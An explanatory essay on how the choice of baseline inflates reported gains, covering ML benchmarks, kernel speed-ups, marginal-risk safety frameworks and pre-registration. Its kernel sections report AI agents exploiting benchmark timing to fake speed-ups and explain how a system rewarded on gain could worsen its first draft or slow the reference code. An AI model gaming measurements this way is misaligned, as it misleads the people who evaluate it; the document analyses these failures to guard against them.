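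McGreivy and Hakim also reran the main results of ten papers against stronger baselines. In nine cases the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the old one, and in seven it beat the neural network. The most cited paper in the review had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times over a standard method on a 64-by-64 grid. Against another standard method on a 7-by-7 grid, its network was only 7 times as fast. Another paper had claimed a 12-fold speed-up, but its method was between 35 and 500 times slower than a more suitable solver.

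The seven-out-of-ten figure comes from a sample of mostly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so it isn't an estimate for the whole field. The review also covers only fluid-related equations and papers available by April 2023. But the 79% figure is based on every qualifying paper found in the review's search, so a few careless teams are unlikely to explain it.

Three papers reported a comparison with a stronger baseline in the body and one with a weaker baseline in the abstract, where most readers would see it. Researchers may also leave out comparisons that they would lose. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on a type of neural network known to be slower than standard methods on these problems, and only 7 mentioned the relative speed anywhere. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a baseline did so in the abstract.

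McGreivy and Hakim attribute the weak baselines partly to ignorance. Many machine-learning researchers don't know the numerical methods well, and numerical analysts have published few benchmarks that would help them choose a baseline. They also blame incentives, because a paper with an impressive speed-up is more likely to get into a prestigious venue. They emphasise researchers' good intentions, and nothing in their evidence shows that a particular team weakened a baseline on purpose.

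### An old recommender that nobody had tuned

Comparing with a well-known method on a shared dataset doesn't guarantee a fair baseline. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examines Movielens 10M, a set of film ratings used to test recommender systems. Researchers train each method on 90% of the ratings and use it to predict the rest. The score is the root mean square error, a measure of how far the predictions typically fall from the true ratings, so lower is better.

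Over five years, papers at leading conferences had reported steady progress on this test. One baseline they beat was Bayesian matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film with a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Published papers gave its error as 0.8197, among the worst on record, while the best new method's was 0.7634.

Rendle and colleagues set the old method up carefully and got an error of 0.7633, level with the best new method and lower than all the others. Better setup cut the old method's error by 0.056, about three times the gap between the leading new methods of 2013 and 2017. Adding refinements that researchers had known about for almost a decade lowered the error to 0.7485.

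The experiments had looked reliable because the data were public, the test was simple, and many papers reported standard deviations. One paper gave a standard deviation of just 0.0004 for the old method. But a standard deviation measures how much the result varies when the same setup is run again, not whether the setup is good. Searching over settings may not help either if the researcher searches the wrong range or overlooks something an experienced user would do automatically, such as shuffling the data.

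Rendle and colleagues attribute the neglect of baselines to the field's incentives. Journals and conferences seldom consider a better result from an old method worth publishing, so a researcher who spends a week tuning a baseline usually gets no paper from it and makes their own method look worse.

They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, which offered a reward to the first team to cut the error of Netflix's own recommender by 10%. Any method that lowered the error helped contestants, so they kept improving simple methods and publishing the results. Reported errors for basic matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on the same test. This drop was slightly larger than the one the leading teams achieved with their complex models between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes.

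The old figures can't support the claim that five years of new methods had beaten the older ones. But the corrected result doesn't prove that the newer methods are worse. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that those methods might also improve with better tuning, and that some introduced useful ideas.

### Models before and after training

When researchers test a new way to train a language model, the baseline is often the same model before the training. Although the two versions differ only in the training, a model's score also depends on how the researchers prompt it, how long an answer they allow, and how their software extracts the final answer. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong format may score zero.

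Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some of these papers claimed that a model gets better at mathematics even if the rewards are random. In most of the seven, the scores reported for the model before training were well below those published by its developer or an independent evaluation. In several cases, even the score after training was below those other scores.

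One paper reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 49% on a set of 500 mathematics problems before training, and that it gained 21.4 points after training with random rewards and 28.8 points with correct ones. An independent evaluation had found that the model scored 64.3% on the same problems before this training. With that baseline, the gain from random rewards would be about 6 points instead of 21, and the gain from correct rewards about 13.5 instead of 29.

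This calculation mixes two setups, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the forum version of the analysis. One team measured the score before training, and another measured the score after it. If the independent setup would also have added 15 points to the trained model's score, the original gain of 21 points would stand. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should test the model before and after training in the same setup, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

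If the training mostly taught the model to present its answers in the expected format, a better prompt would help the untrained model a lot and the trained one very little. The gain from training would be real, but a better prompt could produce much of it, and it would be wrong to call it "improved reasoning". This remains a conjecture until someone tests the trained and untrained models together. The analysis shows that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims are false.

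Chandak and colleagues call the problems accidental. In the language of misuse trials, the control was under-elicited, which can make the new training look more effective than it is.

### Speed-up over starting code

Other benchmarks give an AI system a working program to make faster. The score is the final program's speed-up over the starting code. Suppose an AI system's program runs in 1 second and a human expert's runs in 2 seconds.

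| Starting code | Expert's program | AI's program | Expert's speed-up | AI's speed-up | AI's speed-up ÷ expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 second | 20 | 40 | 2 |

The AI system's final program is identical in both rows, but it scores 4 in the first and 40 in the second. The benchmark's designer could produce the second row by starting from code that repeats every calculation ten times. The last column doesn't change, because dividing one speed-up by another cancels the starting time. A speed-up over starting code is therefore not very informative by itself, but it can be compared with another speed-up over the same code.

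Anthropic publishes figures from two tasks of this kind. The first involves kernels, small programs that carry out a single heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a best speed-up of about 16 times for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and about 74 times for Opus 4 (72.65 in a more detailed passage). If the starting code stayed the same, the best program from Opus 4 ran about 4.6 times as fast as the best from Sonnet 3.7. These are best runs, though, and more attempts tend to produce a better best run.

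The second task is to speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of only 3 times. The two pieces of starting code may have left very different amounts of room for improvement, so the difference in speedups doesn't show that Opus 4 was 25 times better at kernels than at training code.

The starting code also affects whether a model crosses a safety threshold stated as a speedup over that code. Anthropic used the kernel task to help decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards, with thresholds between 4 and 100 times speedup depending on the variant. If the starting code had taken 1.4 times as long, the program that scored 72.65 would have scored about 102, above the highest threshold, without being any faster.

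Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the average speed-up on the training-code task rose from about 3 times with Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. It warns that the multiple depends heavily on the starting code and should not be read as a speed-up in real training. It recommends comparing models with each other and with the human instead.

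By that comparison, the newer model's code ran roughly 17 times as fast as the older model's and 13 times as fast as the researcher's. If everyone began with the same code, the starting code can't have produced either figure. But the human reference is limited to eight hours, and Anthropic doesn't say how far the researcher would get in a week. If the starting code contained many simple inefficiencies, a person might spend most of that time removing them, while a much faster model would have time left for harder improvements. So the comparison with a person still depends somewhat on the starting code and a great deal on the deadline.

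### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. Soon afterwards, outsiders who inspected the kernels discovered that some were bogus, because the system had found a way to pass the tests without doing the work.

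Sakana AI said it had closed many of the loopholes and would revise its paper. It apologised to its readers for the oversight in a statement at the top of a news article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an improved system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark the field generally uses. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all the tasks, but 1.49 times after they excluded those with known flaws. Some kernels had achieved false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

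A few results like these can dominate an average. If 199 programs show no improvement and one shows a false speed-up of 120 times, the ordinary average is about 1.6. The geometric mean, which is the 200th root of the product of the 200 results, is only 1.02. This makes it better suited to ratios, but it is still inflated if the starting code is slow on every task.

The flaws affected both sides of the comparison. Some tests accepted programs that did not do the full calculation, which made the new program's time too short. In other cases, the PyTorch reference was inefficient. Lange and colleagues cite METR's finding that about 40 of the benchmark's 250 tasks had problems. On a task where the reference does redundant work, a system can get a large speed-up by leaving that work out. The new program may be correct, but the reference is a weak control because a competent engineer would not have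 written it that way.

Sakana AI's announcement was wrong because the company mistakenly trusted test results that indicated a hundredfold improvement over a widely used library.

### When the gain is the reward

So far, people have set the baseline, but an AI system may also be able to influence it. This matters most when the system is rewarded for the gain over the baseline.

Suppose a system writes a first draft of a program, revises it several times, and receives a reward after each revision equal to the change in the program's score. Call the score of the draft s₀ and the scores after each revision s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The rewards add up to

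(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last score minus the first. The system can therefore raise its total by a point by making either the final program a point better or the draft a point worse. Going from a draft that scores 60 to a final program that scores 75 earns 15 points, while going from 30 to 70 earns 40, even though the final program is worse.

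Training on this reward would therefore favour bad first drafts, even if the system had no plan to deceive. Bad drafts leave more room for improvement, so attempts that contain them get higher rewards, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

Speed-ups from successive steps multiply rather than add. If the starting code takes t₀ seconds and the final program takes tₙ, the total speed-up is t₀/tₙ, so doubling the starting time raises it as much as halving the final time. Halving the final time gets harder as the program approaches the limits of the hardware, but adding a pointless delay to the starting code can be enough to double the starting time.

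The incentive disappears if the system can't affect the starting score, s₀. Subtracting a fixed s₀ changes every possible total by the same amount, so the system does best by making the final program as good as it can. Lowering the score after the first measurement doesn't help either, because a fall from 50 to 30 loses 20 points and the recovery only regains them. But it does help if the reward counts improvements and ignores declines. The system could then lower the score from 50 to 30 and raise it back ten times, earning 200 points for a program that is no better than when it began. Rewarding only new record scores would prevent this, but would still reward a low start.

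Designers have good reason to use gain as a reward, because tasks differ in difficulty and subtracting the starting score shows how much a system contributed to each one. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes a system that writes and improves kernels, keeps this advantage by using a published baseline. Its reward is the geometric mean of the speed-ups over that baseline, so slowing down a first attempt does not increase the reward. The system may also build on a slower program if the new structure looks promising. On one problem, its best sequence rose from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline's speed, although 76 of the 270 steps brought no improvement or made the program slower.

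Even when the baseline is fixed, a system may still be able to inflate its measured speed-up by interfering with how the benchmark times the system's own program. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that, early in training, 82 of 250 generated programs exploited a gap in the benchmark's timing to appear faster than they were, producing a false overall speed-up of 18 times. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also reports that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) produced code that bypassed the timing. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes implausibly large speed-ups from agents that could see the whole codebase.

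All of these made the new program look faster. Slowing down the reference code would also raise the measured speedup, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) guards against this by restoring the required settings before timing that code. The precaution shows that the designers recognised the danger, but it isn't evidence that an agent has slowed down the reference.

Developers disagree about how much to rely on instructions to prevent such shortcuts. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* puts rules against them in every agent's initial prompt. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* also gives its agents instructions but doesn't count them as enforcement, and uses software to inspect each program for attempts to change the timing or the reference. The second approach is safer because a system trained on the measured speed-up is rewarded for any shortcut that the instructions fail to prevent.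 *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI chip, states as a principle that the evaluator must keep control of the whole measurement.

Another option is to score programs against the physical limits of the hardware, which no agent can alter. *SOL-ExecBench* does this, but it also uses existing programs as scoring baselines, and people review every program that might become a new one. *CompoundingKernel* rejected a hardware-based score as its reward because the score flattens out at high speed-ups and gives little credit for further progress. A plain speed-up doesn't flatten out, which makes it more useful for training but also increases the reward an agent can gain from a slow baseline.

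## Baselines that move as AI models improve

The starting code in a benchmark stays the same unless someone edits it, but a baseline defined as the best available AI rises whenever a company releases a better model. The measured gain from the next model can therefore shrink even if nobody has deliberately adjusted the control.

A moving baseline matters most for marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

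Both kinds of baseline are useful, but letting the baseline rise is a problem when a company has promised to act once the gain reaches a certain size.

### Five small steps

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that makes an attack at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The developer compares each new model with the previous one, and each of its next five models makes an attack 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the last one did.

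| Model | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.71 |

The developer never has to add safeguards, yet the fifth model makes an attack 3.7 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. If the baseline had been fixed at the start, the second model would already have crossed the threshold. Even if each model multiplied the chance of success by 1.49, each increase would stay below the threshold, and five models would multiply the chance by 7.3. Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

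The result also depends on how often the developer releases models. If it had made the same progress in three releases instead of five, each would have been 1.55 times as dangerous as the last, and all three would have crossed the threshold. A company that releases often, even for ordinary commercial reasons, is less likely to cross it.

Rivals' releases have a similar effect. If two companies took turns releasing the models in the table, each company's new model would be 1.69 times as dangerous as its own previous one but only 1.3 times as dangerous as the best model already on the market. Under the ratchet effect, a factory manager loses money when the baseline rises, but a rising baseline helps a developer that wants its gain to stay below a limit.

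Anthropic's 2025 weapons-planning trial is a rough real example. It reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 over the internet alone, which combined a smaller gain from the internet alone to Claude Sonnet 3.7 with another from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.

A baseline that moves only after a model has been assessed need not hide the accumulation. Version 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has such a rule. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis of any public release that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has analysed publicly. A model without such an analysis therefore doesn't raise the baseline. If "significantly" meant 1.5 times, the first model in the table would need no analysis, but the second and fourth would. However, the rule requires only an analysis, not stronger safeguards.

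### What developers compare their models with

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. At least six of the frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

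Other industries use marginal risk too, but usually to prevent standards from falling. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

In its 2025 framework, Amazon considers uplift beyond what public research and existing tools provide, and those tools might include other AI models. Microsoft explicitly includes open-weights models, which anyone can download, in its baseline. Meta sets its critical threshold at the point where an attack would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies released models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would cross Meta's threshold, because the attacker could use the other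 one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the technology news site The Next Web (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

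Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind may lower the security level it recommends for a model if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Williams and colleagues note that the company removed a broader sentence from the previous version, which said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

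Anthropic's policy has changed most. Until February 2026, it let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. This was an exception to a commitment that version 3.0 replaced, which Anthropic described as reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections once its models reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds.

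In its regular risk reports, Anthropic promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected its decision. When such an argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

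Competitors also affect when Anthropic promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong safety case. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if one close competitor has weak safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to it.

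### When attackers already have another model

Comparing a model with competitors' models is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an attacker can already download a model that gives good advice on making a weapon. If another company adds strict safeguards to an equally capable model, the attacker can use the downloadable one instead. The safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users but may prevent very little harm.

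Measuring the difference between two systems is also easier than measuring the absolute risk from either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluators often lack the true outcomes needed to assess a new AI system or the process it would replace, because those outcomes are delayed, unknowable or expensive to collect. This problem is especially severe for catastrophes because they are rare. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose influence and the ability to do safety research.

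The argument that extra safeguards prevent little misuse assumes that attackers know about the less protected model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack, and 10% would succeed with an unprotected model but only 1% with a protected one. If they all use the unprotected model, 10 succeed on average, whether or not the other model has safeguards. But if half of them use the protected model because it is better known or easier to run, 5.5 succeed on average, and removing that model's safeguards would raise this to 10. Williams and colleagues call both assumptions questionable, though they think switching is probably easy in most cases.

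Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model gives a 50% chance of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing the second, and another model gives the reverse. Either model alone gives a 5% chance of completing both steps, but an attacker who uses the better model for each has a 25% chance. A company that judged the models equally dangerous and removed its safeguards would make the attack five times as likely to succeed. Williams and colleagues think using two such models together would probably give attackers some extra benefit.

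For accidents, the number of users matters more than the attacker's alternatives. If a rival's model seriously harms one user in a million through bad health advice, it will harm 50 of its 50 million users. If a company with 100 million users lowers its standards to the rival's level, its model will harm another 100 people. That model is no more dangerous per user than the rival's, but the total harm triples. The argument is also weak for loss of control over an AI system. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing this, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

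Companies may also misjudge their rivals. Williams and colleagues identify three judgements that a company must get right before lowering its safeguards:

- The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.
- The rival's safeguards are weaker.
- Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

If a company is right 80% of the time on each judgement, and its errors are independent, it will be right on all three only about half the time. Even assessing its own model can be difficult, as Anthropic found with Opus 4. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities or keep their safeguards secret. A company under pressure to release also has an incentive to believe that the rival's model is capable and poorly protected.

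Standards could fall across the industry even if every judgement were accurate. Suppose three developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%. If the other three lower their rate to 70%, each is still safer than the fourth but lets through six times as many dangerous requests as before. Smaller increases in risk can also compound, so that ten decisions that each raise the total risk by 5% raise it by 63% altogether.

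Marginal risks need not add up to the total risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to AI with made-up numbers. In its example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first to build such a system determines the outcome. If the developers' chances are independent, the risk of catastrophe is about 89%. If one of them stopped, it would be about 86%. Each developer could therefore truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points to the risk, although the risk would disappear if all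 three stopped.

The case for fewer safeguards is strongest for deliberate misuse when an equally capable open-weights model is well known and easy to run, because nobody can withdraw that model. The case is much weaker for accidents and loss of control. Williams and colleagues examine what the policies permit, and don't document any company lowering its safeguards for this reason.

### A new threshold for novel weapons

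A developer can also change how much help a model must give before it crosses a threshold. From February to May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI systems that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19.

In May, Anthropic changed the threshold to cover systems that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. To meet it, a model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do work, from designing the weapon to using it, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

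Suppose a team has a 5% chance of success by itself, 15% with the model and 40% with a leading specialist. The model triples the team's chances, which most people would call significant help, but it adds only 10 of the 35 percentage points that the specialist would add. So the model would probably cross the old threshold but not the new one.

The new threshold is easier to cross in other respects. It covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, not only weapons that could be far worse. The policy's example of a baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline like this prevents danger from building up unnoticed from one model to the next. But researchers would struggle to recruit enough world-leading specialists for a trial, so the comparison will probably depend on expert judgement.

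In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the change as a "clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies. Anthropic also said that its arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas notes that this is Anthropic's own judgement and that outside reviewers or regulators may disagree. On its website, Anthropic (2026) says the update "revises" the threshold to better track the threat it is concerned about.

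Anthropic's point about its earlier arguments can't show that the change was only a clarification, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. The important cases are models that would have crossed the old threshold but don't cross the new one.

There may now be such models. According to The Next Web's article on Anthropic's August risk report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. A critic could reasonably conclude that these models would have crossed the old threshold, and that Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models were reaching it.

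Anthropic could reply that significant uplift would have crossed the old threshold only for weapons far worse than COVID-19. Its statements don't settle whether this is correct, and they don't show that it changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. It did have an incentive to, because it has promised that once a model crosses the threshold, it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Publishing a verdict under both wordings for each new model would show whether the change made a difference.

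### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. It is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The second test measures a gain over a baseline pace, and Anthropic has changed that baseline twice in 2026.

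Suppose progress on some index averaged 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, and 12 points a year during its fastest extended stretch. Progress is now 14 points a year, but would have slowed to 6 without AI. The table shows how each version of the policy would treat these invented figures, assuming AI's contribution is clear.

| Version | Baseline pace | Pace needed | Does 14 cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
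| 3.0 (February) | Progress in 2018–2024: 10 | 20 | No |
| 3.1 (April) | Expected now without significant AI contributions: 6 | 12 | Yes |
| 3.4 (July) | The higher of that expected pace (6) and the fastest extended pace without significant AI contributions (12) | 24 | No |

The pace part of the threshold is never easier to cross in the July version than in the April one, because the July version keeps the April baseline and adds a second that progress must also double. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress. If AI only makes up for a slowdown caused by something else, progress may just continue at its old pace. This is a sensible reason for the change, but under the July version AI could be responsible for more than half of all progress, as in the example, without crossing this part of the threshold.

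The pace of progress in AI capabilities has to double, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. A year at double the pace would have to deliver two years' worth of improvement, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, since research also needs computing power. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, doubling their output would raise the pace by only 41%, and doubling the pace would require four times the output.

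Anthropic says readers pointed out that the February version's wording could refer to either kind of doubling. The April version removed this ambiguity and, in the company's view, did not significantly change the policy's substance. But it also replaced a historical baseline with a hypothetical one, which could change the verdict, as the table shows.

The choice of years matters too. Anthropic's July baseline uses the fastest pace over at least three model generations. If three such stretches were equally fast, and Anthropic measured each with a standard error of 1 point a year, the fastest would look about 0.85 points a year faster than it was. This is the same selection effect as choosing the highest of several controls, and it would raise the pace needed by about 1.7 points a year.

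AI use during the baseline period can also raise the baseline, much as contamination raises a control arm's score. Suppose progress would have been 10 points a year without AI, but coding assistants raised it to 13 in 2025. If Anthropic counted 2025 as a period without significant AI contributions, progress would have to reach 26 points a year instead of 20 to count as a doubling. The policy excludes periods with significant AI contributions, but Anthropic has to decide when contributions become significant.

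A hypothetical baseline doesn't require choosing which years to compare against, but we have to estimate it. The programmers in METR's study got such an estimate wrong even for their own tasks, and estimating how fast a whole company would have progressed without AI is harder still.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If Anthropic meant how quickly its researchers work, capability progress may have sped up by less. Anthropic also said that its clearest evaluations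 had saturated and no longer registered improvements in capability, so it would have difficulty measuring a doubling against any baseline.

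## Fixing the control in advance through pre-registration

Anthropic numbers and dates each version of its policy, so readers can see when it changed a baseline. Readers of a trial usually see only the final report, which may not show whether the team decided what the control arm could use before or after seeing some scores. Pre-registration is meant to solve this problem by having researchers record the study's design and planned analysis, with a time stamp, before they collect any data. They usually do this in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework. Anyone can then compare the record with the report and spot a change to the control, if the record describes the control in enough detail.

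### What the record has to specify

Suppose the circuit-board company registers this entry: "The control group will have internet access. We will measure how much the model improves performance." The company could follow this entry in at least three ways. The gain is 20 points if it blocks the AI summaries in search results, 15 if it leaves them on, and 10 if it also allows last year's chatbot, which is available online. The company could then report the gain as a difference, a ratio or a share of the gap closed, whichever looked best.

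An entry that binds the company has to cover everything that could change the control's score. It might look like this:

| Setting | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Participants | 320 adults who have never studied or worked in electronics, 160 in each arm |
| Treatment arm | Web search and version 4.2 of the company's model, with the same settings throughout |
| Control arm | Web search on company laptops, with AI summaries off and a published list of blocked AI sites; no posting, e-mail or messaging |
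| Preparation | One hour in each arm, spent practising with the model or with web search |
| Time and pay | Two hours for one board; £40, plus £20 for finding the fault |
| AI use in the control arm | Laptops log every page; the main analysis keeps everyone in their assigned arm, and a second analysis corrects for logged AI use |
| Gain | Difference in the share of people who find the fault, with a 95% interval and both arms' scores |
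| Pilots | Two, with 12 people each; the company raised the time limit from one hour to two after the first |
| Decision | The company will advertise the model for repairs only if the whole interval is above 5 points, and will publish the result either way |

The entry on AI use matters because the company may want to drop control participants who cheat. They probably differ from those who don't, so dropping them would undo the balance created by random assignment. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their assigned arm, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main analysis. The second analysis can divide the measured gain by the fraction of the control arm that didn't cheat, to correct for contamination. This correction assumes that the cheaters were otherwise typical and benefited from the model as much as the treatment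 arm did.

People who drop out create a similar choice. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the gain at cell culture was 13.5 points among everyone assigned to either arm (P = 0.059) and 17 points among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). Only the larger gain is significant at the conventional 5% level. Hong and colleagues reported both and used the full group for their main results. A team that had not committed to one analysis in advance could report only the result it preferred.

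In an automated benchmark, preparing a method means tuning it. The researchers would register the baseline program, its version, and the number of settings they will try for each method. In the earlier example, registering ten settings each for the old and new methods would have prevented the false 3-point advantage.

Registering the decision stops the company from reinterpreting the result afterwards. In a safety test, the company would state in the entry which results would lead to stronger safeguards. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues want developers who report benchmark tests of dangerous capabilities to state what findings would have shown their conclusions to be wrong, and whether they registered these conditions in advance.

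### Evidence that registration changes results

Researchers use "pre-registration" for records that vary widely in detail. A basic registration may give little more than a study's title, dates and main outcomes. A pre-analysis plan adds the hypotheses, the rules for cleaning the data and the statistical methods. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the design before the data exist, and the journal decides at that point whether to publish the study.

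The best-known evidence on basic registration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, compared with the roughly 14 expected at the earlier rate. All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

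Registration could explain the fall, because it requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers might have presented as the main outcome if they hadn't had to register one.

But registration and publication date coincide exactly in these data, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. One candidate is the ordinary care that patients in the placebo groups received, which was better in the later trials and left less for a new drug to add. The type of control hardly changed, since placebos were the comparison in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that better care could be responsible and say that their design doesn't allow conclusions about cause.

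*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) compares economics studies from the same years. It covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. The paper looks for signs of p-hacking, trying different analyses until a result counts as statistically significant. If nobody did this, and journals didn't favour significant results, roughly as many results should fall just short of the significance threshold as just past it. A surplus just past it suggests that one or both have happened.

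Registration alone made no detectable difference. But 44 of the 83 registered articles also had a pre-analysis plan, and their results close to the 5% threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant than those of the other registered articles. Estimates by Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that journals were 1.38 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one when the registration included a plan, compared with 2.09 times when it did not.

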